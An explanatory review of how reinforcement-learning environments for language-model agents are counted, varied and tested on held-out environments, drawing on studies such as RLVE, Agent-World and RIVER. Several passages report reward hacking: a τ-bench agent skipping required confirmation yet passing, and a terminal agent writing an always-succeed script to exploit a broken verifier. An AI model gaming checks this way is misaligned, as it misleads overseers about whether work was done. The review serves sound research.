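# Measuring the diversity of reinforcement learning environments and testing language-model agents on held-out ones

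## Environments, tasks and what "held out" can mean

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through software, for example by searching files, calling tools, editing records or clicking through web pages. It reads the result of each step before taking the next. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The attempts take place in simulated worlds called environments, and building these has become an industry. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, cite a news report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

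A developer that pays for hundreds or thousands of environments wants an agent that also works in ones it wasn't trained on. The usual evidence that an agent can do this is a measure of how varied the training environments are, together with the agent's success rate on environments that the developer kept out of training. Both depend on what counts as an environment, and the success rate also depends on how much the test environments differ from the training ones.

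### One round of training

The running example is a simulated customer-service desk for an online shop, from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Its database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, and a written policy that limits what it may do (for instance, a customer can exchange an order only after delivery). A second language model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues built the desk for testing, but the same parts could also be used for training.

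A round starts with a task, such as a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, presents this situation to the model. It supplies the policy and the tool definitions, sets the format for tool calls, runs each call and passes back the result. The model responds with actions, which are either messages to the customer or tool calls. Each tool call returns an observation, such as an order record or an error message.

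When the conversation ends, the verifier determines whether the agent completed the task. At this desk, the verifier is a short program with two checks. The final database must match the one state that correct handling would produce, and the agent's messages must contain the facts the customer asked for, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. What the agent says it did doesn't affect the database check. In a similar example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

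Then comes the update. Under a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares them. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the score of attempt $i$, its advantage, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets roughly +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the successful attempts more probable and that of the failures less so. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task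 teaches nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks that are hard but solvable, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

That formula doesn't include the customer's interests. Whatever the model did in a successful attempt becomes more likely, including actions that didn't contribute to the success.

### More attempts, more tasks, more environments

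Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper, define an environment as an executable rule set:

$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, \mathcal{Y})$$

For the customer-service desk, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the database and conversation, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition rule $T$ determines how each action changes the state (calling the return tool marks the order "return requested"). $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations, and $\Omega$ is the interface that produces them from the state. $\mathcal{Y}$ covers feedback signals, such as rewards, test results and the flag that ends an episode. A task belongs to an environment and consists of a goal, constraints, a starting condition and a success check. The customer-service desk has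 115 tasks.

A developer who wants more training material has three options. The easiest is to rerun the same 115 tasks at this desk and collect more trajectories, the step-by-step records of attempts. The second is to add tasks by writing new requests for the same desk. The third is to build a different desk, such as one where a refund needs a supervisor's approval or where a lookup returns only part of a record. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "environment scaling" for this third option. They reason that an agent that encounters only one set of rules can rely on a fixed strategy, while an agent that encounters many has to work out the rules as it goes.

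By this definition, a shop that sells garden tools instead of pet beds is hardly a new environment, even if its pages look very different. Zhang and colleagues describe generators in which code fixes the rules and a language model then fills in the products, names and stories. This makes the text more varied but leaves the core interaction the same. To distinguish real differences from cosmetic ones, they propose a behavioral distance, computed from the interaction records that agents would collect in each environment.

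Few developers count environments this strictly. Barber and Denain found that the terms are not standardized and that usage differs by field. For example, one simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains a single task. A collection of 1,000 coding environments may thus be 1,000 code repositories that an agent works on with the same commands and a verifier grades in the same way. Under the stricter definition, these are probably closer to 1,000 tasks than to 1,000 environments. Counts from different developers can be compared only after checking what each developer counted.

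At this scale, developers mostly use a generator, a program or model that produces environments or tasks from templates, parameters or prompts. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a generator that made 1,000 tool-use environments, each consisting of code backed by a database. *Agent-World* (2026) describes a process that starts from a list of topics. A research agent mines the web for data on each topic and stores the data in a database, a coding agent writes tools and tests for them, and a last stage produces tasks whose results a program can check. An environment's authoring pipeline consists of all the people, models, prompts, templates, filters and verifiers that shape it. Environments from one pipeline probably share many features that a list of topics would not reveal, such as how tools report errors or how many steps a typical task takes.

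### Five things a test can hold out

"Held out" means only that something in the test was absent from training. In the customer-service desk example, it could be any of the following:

1. New instances. The agent trained on returning a water bottle from one order and now has to return a lamp from another. The kind of request, the tools and the policy are all familiar.
2. New tasks. Training covered returns and cancellations, and the test asks for exchanges at the same desk.
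3. A new environment from the same pool. Yao and colleagues also built an airline desk, with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, its own tools, and rules on baggage and cabin class. An agent that trained at the shop desk would find new rules there. But both desks came out of one process, in which people designed the database layout, tools and policies, GPT-4 helped write the code that filled the database, and people then refined the tasks by watching a GPT-4 agent attempt them. This is a same-source test.
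4. A new generator or author. Another team, with other models and templates, builds the test desk. This is an independent-source test.
5. A new harness. The desk stays as it was, but the tool definitions, the output format or the order of the information in the prompt changes.

The first four run roughly from near to far, but changes of the same kind can differ a lot in size. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a telecom desk in τ-bench's successor where the customer can also call tools, so it differs more from the shop than the airline does. A developer can change the harness alone or combine that change with any of the other four. Harness changes deserve a separate category because they can greatly reduce performance by themselves. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, made a trained web agent fail most of its tasks just by reversing the order of the fields in its observations.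 *AgriManager* (2026) notes that most older work on generalization in reinforcement learning assumed the same interface in training and deployment.

Distinguishing the harness from the environment takes some care. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes by the part of the interaction they affect: the user's request, the tools, the observations, or all of these together in a new domain. One of its tests renames the field that holds a tool's inputs from "arguments", the name used in training, to "args". The tool works as before, so only the harness has changed. In another test, a tool keeps the same interface but multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.5, which is a change in the rules. Independent-source tests usually include both kinds of change, so a low score doesn't show a developer which one the agent failed to handle.

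*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can differ between these levels. The study trained small models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, training the larger model only on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training it on the full range of WebShop tasks raised its WebShop score by 57.9 points, but raised its average in four other environments, including a household simulator and a crafting game, by only 4.75 points. Training it in BabyAI, a grid world, instead lowered its average in other environments by 3.2 points. Hard shopping tasks and a household simulator can both be called "held out", but testing on the first would make the model appear to generalize far better than testing on the second. Because each model trained in a single environment,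 these results don't show what training in hundreds would do.

### Goals as well as skills

A new environment tests both whether an agent can still do the task and what behavior it learned in training. Suppose every customer in training asks only for things that company policy allows. An agent that grants every request then earns the same reward as one that applies the policy, so training doesn't favor either one. The two agents first behave differently in an environment where a customer asks for something the policy forbids. Granting every request is a proxy behavior, meaning one that earns reward in training without serving the intended goal.

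The standard demonstration predates today's language-model agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

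A program generated each CoinRun level, so the levels varied, but the coin was always at the end. These agents would have scored well on newly generated levels as long as the generator kept putting the coin there. Even modest variation can help if it is in the right feature of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

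CoinRun's reward was correct, but its training levels didn't separate the coin from the end of the level. At the customer-service desk, the reward itself has a gap. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass both of the verifier's checks. Exploiting such a gap is reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. Testing an agent with this habit at an airline desk whose verifier had the same gap would not reveal the problem, because the verifier would count the forbidden shortcut as a success.

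Researchers disagree about what makes an agent general and how well current tests can detect it. Some think more environments produce more general agents. *RLVE* (2025) supports this view with a suite of 400 environments, finding that expanding the suite consistently improved language models' reasoning. Others think the choice of environments matters more than their number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), for example, attributes transfer to how much information an environment's states contain and how much planning it requires. The most skeptical view is that held-out scores overstate generalization because test and training environments share structure. Zhang and colleagues list a similar concern among the objections to their own position, that agents may overfit to the quirks of a synthetic suite.

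## The case that more environments make agents generalize

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained language model separately for each job. GPT-3 could do many jobs from a few examples in its prompt, and it differed from earlier models mainly in scale. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect a similar shift in reinforcement learning. They say developers still fine-tune models on a few specialized environments, and the resulting skills break down outside them. They predict that training across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments, so it stands to profit if developers agree.

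They estimate how much material this would take, measured in years of human work. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, trained on about 600,000 math problems, which comes to six years of continuous work at five minutes per problem. Scaling reinforcement learning to the computing budgets of frontier pretraining would take roughly 10,000 years of work. Much of this could come from what they call replication training, in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a detailed specification and passes if its version behaves identically. But years of work measure the volume of training material, not its diversity. If a model spent all 10,000 years writing code in one sandbox under one pass rule, it would have trained on many tasks but very few environments, by the definition that Zhang and colleagues use.

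*RLVE* argues that the number of environments is a separate axis of scale, and that a developer can't make up for having too few with more problems or more attempts. For example, a program that writes multiplication problems never runs out of them, so a developer with that single environment already has unlimited data. If models lacked only volume, that environment would be enough, but it has just one set of rules, however long the model trains in it.

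### Why new rules should teach what new tasks can't

Suppose every refund at the customer-service desk takes effect as soon as the agent calls the refund tool. The agent never needs to check whether a refund went through, even if it practices on 10,000 different requests there. Now suppose half of the desks in training hold refunds until a supervisor approves them. An agent that assumes success will fail refund tasks at those desks, so it has to read the tool's response to work out which kind of desk it is at.

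Zhang and colleagues put this in terms of what each kind of training optimizes. Let $V(E)$ be the agent's average return on the tasks of environment $E$, after a set number of steps in which it can adapt. Adding tasks to a single environment $E_0$ raises $V(E_0)$. Adding environments aims at the average over a whole distribution of them, $\mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}[V(E)]$. They measure the mismatch between the two as

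$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\big[\,|V(E) - V(E_0)|\,\big]$$

The absolute value keeps gains and losses from canceling. If an agent scores 0.5 at its home desk, 0.9 at half the other desks and 0.1 at the rest, the average difference is zero, but $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ is 0.4.

The formula shows that the two kinds of training have different targets, but not that training on a sample of environments gets an agent to the second target. An agent could learn 500 separate strategies for 500 environments and have no strategy for the next one. Experiments have to determine how many environments it takes, and how different they must be, before learning separate strategies works less well than learning to adapt.

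Zhang and colleagues limit their case for large numbers of environments to agents that will have to cope with rules they haven't seen. They largely agree that when an agent will work under one stable set of rules, more tasks under those rules may bring most of the practical benefit. Even then, they suggest training on close variants of the target environment, with rearranged layouts or different records, to make the agent less brittle. They also accept that careful human design is often the fastest way to get good environments.

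### RLVE: 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments

The most direct experiment on the number of environments is in *RLVE*. Each of its 400 environments has a prompt template, a program that generates problems at an adjustable difficulty, and a verifier. In one environment, the program generates a random function, differentiates it and asks the model for an antiderivative of the result. The verifier then differentiates the model's answer and checks that it matches the function in the prompt. Other environments come from programming contests, logic puzzles and classic algorithms. The research team wrote all 400 by hand after finding that language models had trouble producing clear prompts and robust verifiers.

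The model reads one problem and writes one answer. It has no tools, can't run code and doesn't change a simulated world. Zhang and colleagues would probably describe the suite more as 400 families of reasoning problems, each with its own verifier, than as 400 sets of interaction rules. The results are therefore strong evidence about breadth in reasoning but weaker evidence about agents that act over many steps.

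For the scaling experiment, the team randomly set aside 50 environments and generated 50 test problems from each, 2,500 in all. It randomly chose 256 of the other 350 environments for training and built nested subsets of 1, 4 and 16 from those. It trained four models separately on each set: a 7-billion-parameter base model and three 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already received various kinds of reasoning training. All four models did better on the held-out problems with each increase in the number of training environments. The paper shows these gains as learning curves but doesn't give numerical values.

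The controls are good. All runs used the same training setup, with 128 problems in each update and 16 attempts at each problem. The generators never run out, so even the single-environment run didn't repeat problems. Each environment began at its easiest level and added a harder one whenever the model got at least 90% right at the current top level, so the runs with few environments didn't stall for lack of harder problems. Computing time was only roughly equal, because it also depends on answer length and how many problems the algorithm discards. The 256-environment run did better on new environments, even though each of its environments supplied only about one problem every two updates, while the single environment supplied all 128 in every update.

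The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the number of environments or their variety. The set of one was multiplication, the set of four added division, sorting and a number game based on Euclid's algorithm, and the set of 16 added graph problems, logic and geometry. Each larger set was therefore also more varied, and the team trained on only one set of each size. They could have measured how much the choice of environments matters by training on several random sets of 16, and tested the effect of number with little variety by training on 16 kinds of arithmetic.

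A larger training set is also more likely to include an environment that closely resembles a test environment, especially as the same team wrote both. For example, the test set includes a Skyscraper puzzle and a Countdown game in which the model has to get close to a target number. The set of 256 includes a variant of the Skyscraper puzzle and a Countdown game in which the model has to hit the target exactly. The set of 16 includes neither of these variants. Some of the gain from 16 to 256 environments may come from such pairs.

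*RLVE* also reports results on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic, this time after training on all 400 environments. Training started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems. About 1,100 more GPU hours on the 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more hours on its original data instead raised it by 0.49. A second comparison started from a model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Under the same training setup, the 400 environments led to scores about 2 points higher than DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 math problems.

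These gains are valuable because they can't come from training on environments similar to the test environments in the same suite. But neither comparison varies the number of environments. The first compares new material with data the model had exhausted, which already covered mathematics, coding, logic, science and instruction following. Both also include the effect of adaptive difficulty, which consistently beat a fixed range in a separate test on the same 256 environments. No run tested on the outside benchmarks used 16 or 100 environments, so the 3.37-point gain shows that the full method works, but not how much the number of environments contributed.

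### Agent-World: from 0 environments to 1,978

*Agent-World* studies agents more like the ones this debate is about. Its environments have databases and tools, and its tasks take more than 20 turns on average. The team trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, and tested each model on four domains from three existing benchmarks. MCPMark tests work with real software services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. BFCL tests function calling, and τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench. Other groups built all three benchmarks, so these are independent-source tests.

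The average over the four domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then more slowly.

| Test domain | Qwen3-8B before training (%) | After training on the full set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCPMark, Postgres database | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| BFCL, web search | 7.0 | 47.0 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 35.4 | 44.5 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 26.5 | 40.0 |

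The last two rows come from the paper's main results for the finished model. They are slightly too low to produce an average of 38.5, so they may come from a different run than the scaling curve does.

About half of the rise in the average comes from web search. Results outside these four domains are mixed. The finished model's score rose from 34.0% to 72.8% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, stayed at 4.0% on MCPMark's browser tasks, and fell from 90.2% to 83.3% on one of BFCL's categories of simpler function calls.

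The 18.4% at the left end of the curve is exactly the average of the published scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before any of this training. *Agent-World* first uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate 40,000 trajectories from a version of Doubao-Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model, and then trains it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. If the later points on the curve include the fine-tuning stage, as the finished model does, some of the 20-point rise comes from imitating another model. The increases from 10 environments upward are safer evidence, because they compare models that all had some training.

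*Agent-World* doesn't report whether the amount of data or computing stayed the same as environments were added. Its environments, unlike *RLVE*'s, don't generate endless problems on demand, so fewer environments could easily have meant fewer distinct tasks.

*Agent World Model* found that training on 10 of its environments made the model worse on outside benchmarks, while training on 100 brought large gains and training on 526 brought more. The largest run had 3,315 tasks, about six per environment, and used 64 of them in each of up to 96 updates, so the model would see each task about twice. With 10 environments, and so about 60 tasks, the same number of updates would repeat each task about 100 times. If the small run lasted that long, the decline could have come from repeating so few tasks, and 60 tasks spread over 60 environments might have done similar damage.

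The same doubt applies to *EnvFactory* (2026), which reports that scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose for three model sizes as the number of training environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. Each run combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The paper describes the smaller second gain as diminishing returns, but the second step also added fewer environments (10, compared with 25 in the first).

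### One budget, four kinds of coding problem

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared putting a fixed number of problems in one environment with dividing them among four. They trained Qwen3-8B Base in both ways. One run used 20,000 problems from a single environment, in which the model writes a function that fits a description and some example inputs and outputs. The other used 5,000 problems from that environment and 5,000 from each of three more, in which the model respectively predicts what a given function will output, finds an input that would produce a given output, and finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

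Dividing the budget clearly improved results on two mathematics benchmarks, which neither run had trained for. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the divided run did slightly worse when the model had one attempt per problem and better when it had ten. The single-environment run got better at easy coding problems but worse at medium ones, a tradeoff that the divided run didn't show. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that the number of environments is another axis of scale.

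Their other experiments suggest that more problems of the same kind would not have achieved this. Increasing the number of real programming-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little improvement. But training on the 20,000 problems spread over four environments gave better results on mathematics than training on the 25,000 real ones, both for Qwen3-8B Base and a Llama model of similar size.

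Of these studies, this one controls best for data volume, since its two main runs had the same number of problems. But it is very small, with four environments that all involve short functions and a single answer. The three added environments also differ in kind from the first. Predicting a function's output requires working through a calculation step by step, which is plausibly good practice for mathematics. A run with all 20,000 problems in that environment might have improved mathematics just as much, in which case the benefit came from the choice of environment rather than the number of environments. Sancaktar and colleagues note that different environments can help different skills.

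### Comparing across suites

One rough comparison suggests that the number of environments is not the main thing that makes agents better. *Agent-World* tested several 8-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained from Qwen3-8B, including one trained on the 526 environments from *Agent World Model* and one trained on 191 environments from a different pipeline, EnvScaler. The model trained on fewer environments scored higher on all three benchmark suites: 5.6% against 2.4% on MCPMark, 47.6% against 40.0% on BFCL and 37.9% against 34.4% on τ²-bench. On MCPMark and BFCL, the model trained on 526 environments did no better than the original Qwen3-8B.

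The comparison isn't controlled. EnvScaler's recipe adds supervised fine-tuning, and *Agent World Model* suggests that the tasks EnvScaler started from may overlap with τ²-bench. *Agent World Model*'s tests on an older version of BFCL also gave a very different ranking, with its model at 65.9% and EnvScaler's at 36.8%. Differences this large between pipelines and test setups could hide the effect of a few hundred extra environments.

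*DIVE* (2026) kept the pipeline fixed while comparing two ways of expanding a training set for tool use, though only with supervised fine-tuning. Going from 12,000 to 48,000 examples with the same search and browsing tools mainly improved the model at familiar routines. Widening the range of tools and tasks brought larger and more consistent gains on outside benchmarks. This supports the claim that volume can't replace variety, which is also the claim that *RLVE* and the coding study best support. It is weaker evidence that the number of environments itself matters, because *DIVE* deliberately varied the kinds of tools. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), a study of multimodal agents with a fixed budget of 7,680 training samples, adding environments sometimes lowered performance.

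## The case that the choice of environments matters more than their number

An environment that teaches a bad habit can undo what an agent learned in a good one. Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, the grid world that lowered its average score in other environments, and its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, which none of their other four environments does, and they think the model came to depend on the list. When they trained the model in the crafting game TextCraft first, its WebShop score rose to 38.3, then fell to 23.0 after training in BabyAI.

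Other pairings help. For example, training in SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine, raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because the model learned to write better search queries. Results like these support the view that a few well-chosen environments can work better than many, and that the properties of each environment predict transfer better than the number of environments does, though it is hard to find out which properties matter.

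### Rich states and long plans

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study led by researchers at Meta, proposes two. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, the household simulator ALFWorld, the science laboratory simulator SciWorld, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

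The first property, state information richness, is how much information the agent has to process at each step to find what it needs. The team estimated it from the average number of characters in a state, which works only because all four environments describe their states concisely; in a wordier environment, the measure would also count padding.

The second property, planning complexity, is how hard it is to make a multi-step plan that reaches the goal. To estimate it, the team had the model make 128 attempts in each environment before the main training, stopped each attempt at 50 steps, and averaged the number of steps, counting every failure as 50.

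To compare the training environments, the team ranked the trained models in each unseen environment and added up the ranks. The best possible total is 3.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Average attempt length | Total of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

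SciWorld and Sokoban, which combine long states with long plans, were the best training environments. WebShop has long product pages but needs little planning, and ALFWorld has the shortest states. Realism didn't help much. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve manipulating objects in similar ways, yet the model trained in ALFWorld succeeded on only 10.0% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 13.0% for the model trained in Sokoban.

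Before any of this training, however, the model had succeeded on 18.0% of SciWorld tasks. Training lowered the test score in all 12 combinations of training and test environment in this comparison, so the ranking shows only which environments do the least damage to existing abilities.

Four environments are also very few for testing two properties, and neither property alone reproduces the ranking. The team calls its evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The team did rule out one simple alternative explanation, that a model loses more elsewhere the more it learns in training. Training longer in Sokoban raised the gain from 35.7 to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6, but Sokoban still ranked second.

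Another weakness of the planning measure is that it largely reflects how often the starting model fails, because it counts every failure as 50 steps. Ranking the four environments by the starting model's success rate gives the same order as ranking them by the measure. The same environments would score differently with a stronger model, so a developer would have to measure them again for each model. Xi and colleagues' results also suggest that an environment's usefulness for training depends on the model. Of their five training environments, TextCraft was the worst for transfer with a 3-billion-parameter model and the best with a 7-billion-parameter one.

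### Adding irrelevant detail

The Meta team then changed one property directly by adding text irrelevant to the goal to the states in half of the training attempts, such as the color of a wall, or a monitor in the ALFWorld house showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Combined success in the unseen environments rose by 7.0% for training in ALFWorld, 33.4% for WebShop and 5.7% for Sokoban. The model trained in WebShop averaged 17.7% instead of 13.3%, close to the 18.0% it averaged before training.

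This result is stronger evidence than the ranking, because the environment is otherwise unchanged. It also shows that a developer can get better transfer without building anything new. But it only partly fits the richness explanation. ALFWorld has by far the shortest states, so it should have gained the most from extra text, yet WebShop gained much more. The irrelevant text may work mainly by teaching the model to ignore distractions.

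Choices outside the environment also had large effects. The team compared a starting model given supervised fine-tuning on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld with one that wasn't. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell by 11% in the fine-tuned model and by 56% in the model without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning made abilities it didn't cover more fragile. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the Sokoban score fell by 36% in the fine-tuned model and rose by 2% in the model without fine-tuning.

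The second choice was whether the model reasoned step by step before acting. A fine-tuned model trained in ALFWorld succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. But a model trained in WebShop did slightly better in Sokoban without reasoning. In this study, the choice of environment mattered less than how the model was set up. Switching between training environments never changed a fine-tuned model's score in an unseen environment by more than 5.3 points.

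### RIVER: fewer environments with better verifiers

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, emphasize a different property, the quality of the verifier. They study agents that type commands into a computer terminal, starting from TMax, a public collection of about 14,400 synthetic terminal environments. In one TMax task, the agent must reproduce the behavior of a program that compares software versions. The supplied program is broken and reports success for every input, and the verifier checks only that the agent's program gives the same results. In one attempt, the agent noticed this, wrote a script that always reports success, and got full reward. Other verifiers reject correct work, including one that expects a wrong value for a formula stated in the task.

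The RIVER recipe filters the collection in two steps. First, GPT-5.4 checks each environment's instructions, files and verifier for defects. It passed 35.8% of TMax's environments and judged the verifier too weak in 40.4%. Second, GPT-5.4 attempts each remaining task twice, and the recipe drops tasks the model fails both times. About 3,500 environments remain.

RIVER also penalizes repetition. If both a command and its output closely resemble those of an earlier turn, the algorithm subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of every token in the repeated turn. The team also tried rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing. The agents checked more often, but their scores didn't improve, so the final recipe has only the repetition penalty.

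Reinforcement learning on fewer than 30% of the TMax environments produced larger gains than those reported for the full collection. For models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gains were on average 106% larger on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from filtering the environments and how much came from the penalty. The paper credits the result to the whole recipe in one place and treats it as a test of environment quality in another. The TMax scores also come from its developers' own report, and the two training setups differed slightly.

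A smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B gives a better idea of what filtering contributes:

| Training | Average score on four terminal benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.5 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on 3,500 random TMax environments | 17.7 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the full RIVER recipe | 19.4 |

Random environments produced 5.2 of the 6.9 points gained. Filtering probably accounts for at most the remaining 1.7 points at this size. Some of those may come from the penalty, which in a separate comparison noticeably improved the average compared with training on task success alone. The 1.7-point difference is itself uncertain, because each setup had only three runs, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

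A better filter might achieve more, because many defective environments probably remained in the filtered set. Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked a sample without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105 environments that GPT-5.4 had labeled defective, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had labeled clean.

Yao, Pang and colleagues also tested how many subject areas training needs. They divided the filtered environments into eight areas, such as debugging, security and data processing, and tested on about 300 held-out tasks. The fine-tuned model solved 32.3% of these before reinforcement learning. Training in all eight areas raised this to 53.9%, training in four to 53.6%, and training in just two, with about 800 environments, to 49.2%. Scores also improved in areas left out of training. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as not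 repeating failed commands, while knowledge of particular tools comes from earlier training. But the test tasks came from the same source as the training environments, and every environment was a terminal, so the results are stronger evidence that agents can do without training in some subjects than that they can do without training under different rules.

### One sandbox for every subject

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained models in a single environment. It is a basic virtual computer, or sandbox, with three tools, which run commands, edit files and end the task. In the training tasks, the model answers questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and other texts. The sandbox stores these texts as files, often among irrelevant ones, so the model has to find what it needs.

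Sandbox scores for Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose in all seven test areas, including mathematics (from 32.5 to 53.3), chemistry (from 49.3 to 63.3) and instruction following (from 29.0 to 38.7). The training tasks covered none of these areas. A stronger 30-billion-parameter coding model gained 12.2 points on questions about long documents, but it gained no more than 3 points in any other area and got slightly worse in two.

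Part of the small model's gain came from learning to use the computer at all. Before training, it scored 46.0 in mathematics without the sandbox and 32.5 with it. Its average number of turns per task fell from 23.7 to 7.0 after training. The test tasks were very different from one another, but they used the same tools as training. The study shows that one flexible environment can support skills in many subjects, but it doesn't test whether the agent could handle new rules.

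The choice of tasks within the sandbox made a large difference. When Cheng and colleagues put the same texts in the prompt instead of in files, the mathematics score reached only 37.7. Training on software engineering tasks gave a mathematics score of 36.5 and lowered the physics and chemistry scores. Counting environments would not distinguish these runs.

### Mixtures of equal size

Most of these comparisons change the amount of data along with the choice of data. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) instead trained models on different mixtures of the six task types in ALFWorld, with the same amount of data in each.

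| Training mixture | Success on picking up and placing an object (%) | Success on all six types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing only | 63 | 59 |
| Four other types | 82 | 80 |
| All six types | 76 | 74 |

Training on four task types beat training on all six, even on a task that the four didn't include. It also beat training on that task alone by 19 points. So variety helped, but adding the last two types didn't. One possible reason the four types were enough for the omitted task is that picking up and placing an object is already part of tasks such as heating or cooling it, so practicing the longer tasks also teaches the shorter one.

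The same pattern appeared in TextWorld, a generator of text adventures. One model trained only in worlds with eight rooms and three objects, while another split the same number of attempts between those worlds and worlds with two rooms and twelve objects. The first model did better on all four test settings. These included the twelve-object worlds, where it succeeded 50% of the time and the second model 41%, although only the second had practiced there.

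More types did improve results in SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks from real code repositories. Training on five repositories instead of one, again with the same amount of data, raised the score on a test covering all five from 11% to 22%, though the experiment had only 90 training tasks and 25 test tasks. All three experiments varied tasks or settings within one environment, so they support careful choice in general more than they show how to choose between environments.

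### The reply from those who favor number

A developer can only select from the environments it has. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large model on nearly one million tasks selected from several million. The team kept tasks with reliable rewards that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Even after this strict selection, the training set was huge. RIVER likewise selected 3,500 environments from more than 14,000. Tasks also become too easy as a model improves, so a developer that keeps training needs a steady supply of new ones.

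A second reply is that these comparisons do not separate number from quality. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), a study of agents that search for and combine information, training on a selected set of tasks gave a score of 27.2%, compared with 21.0% for the full pool of 21,000 under the same recipe. But the rewards differed enough to contribute to an update in 71% of the groups of attempts at the selected tasks, compared with 38% for the full pool. The full pool may have scored lower because more than half of its groups contributed nothing to training, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger pool of equally useful tasks would have done better.

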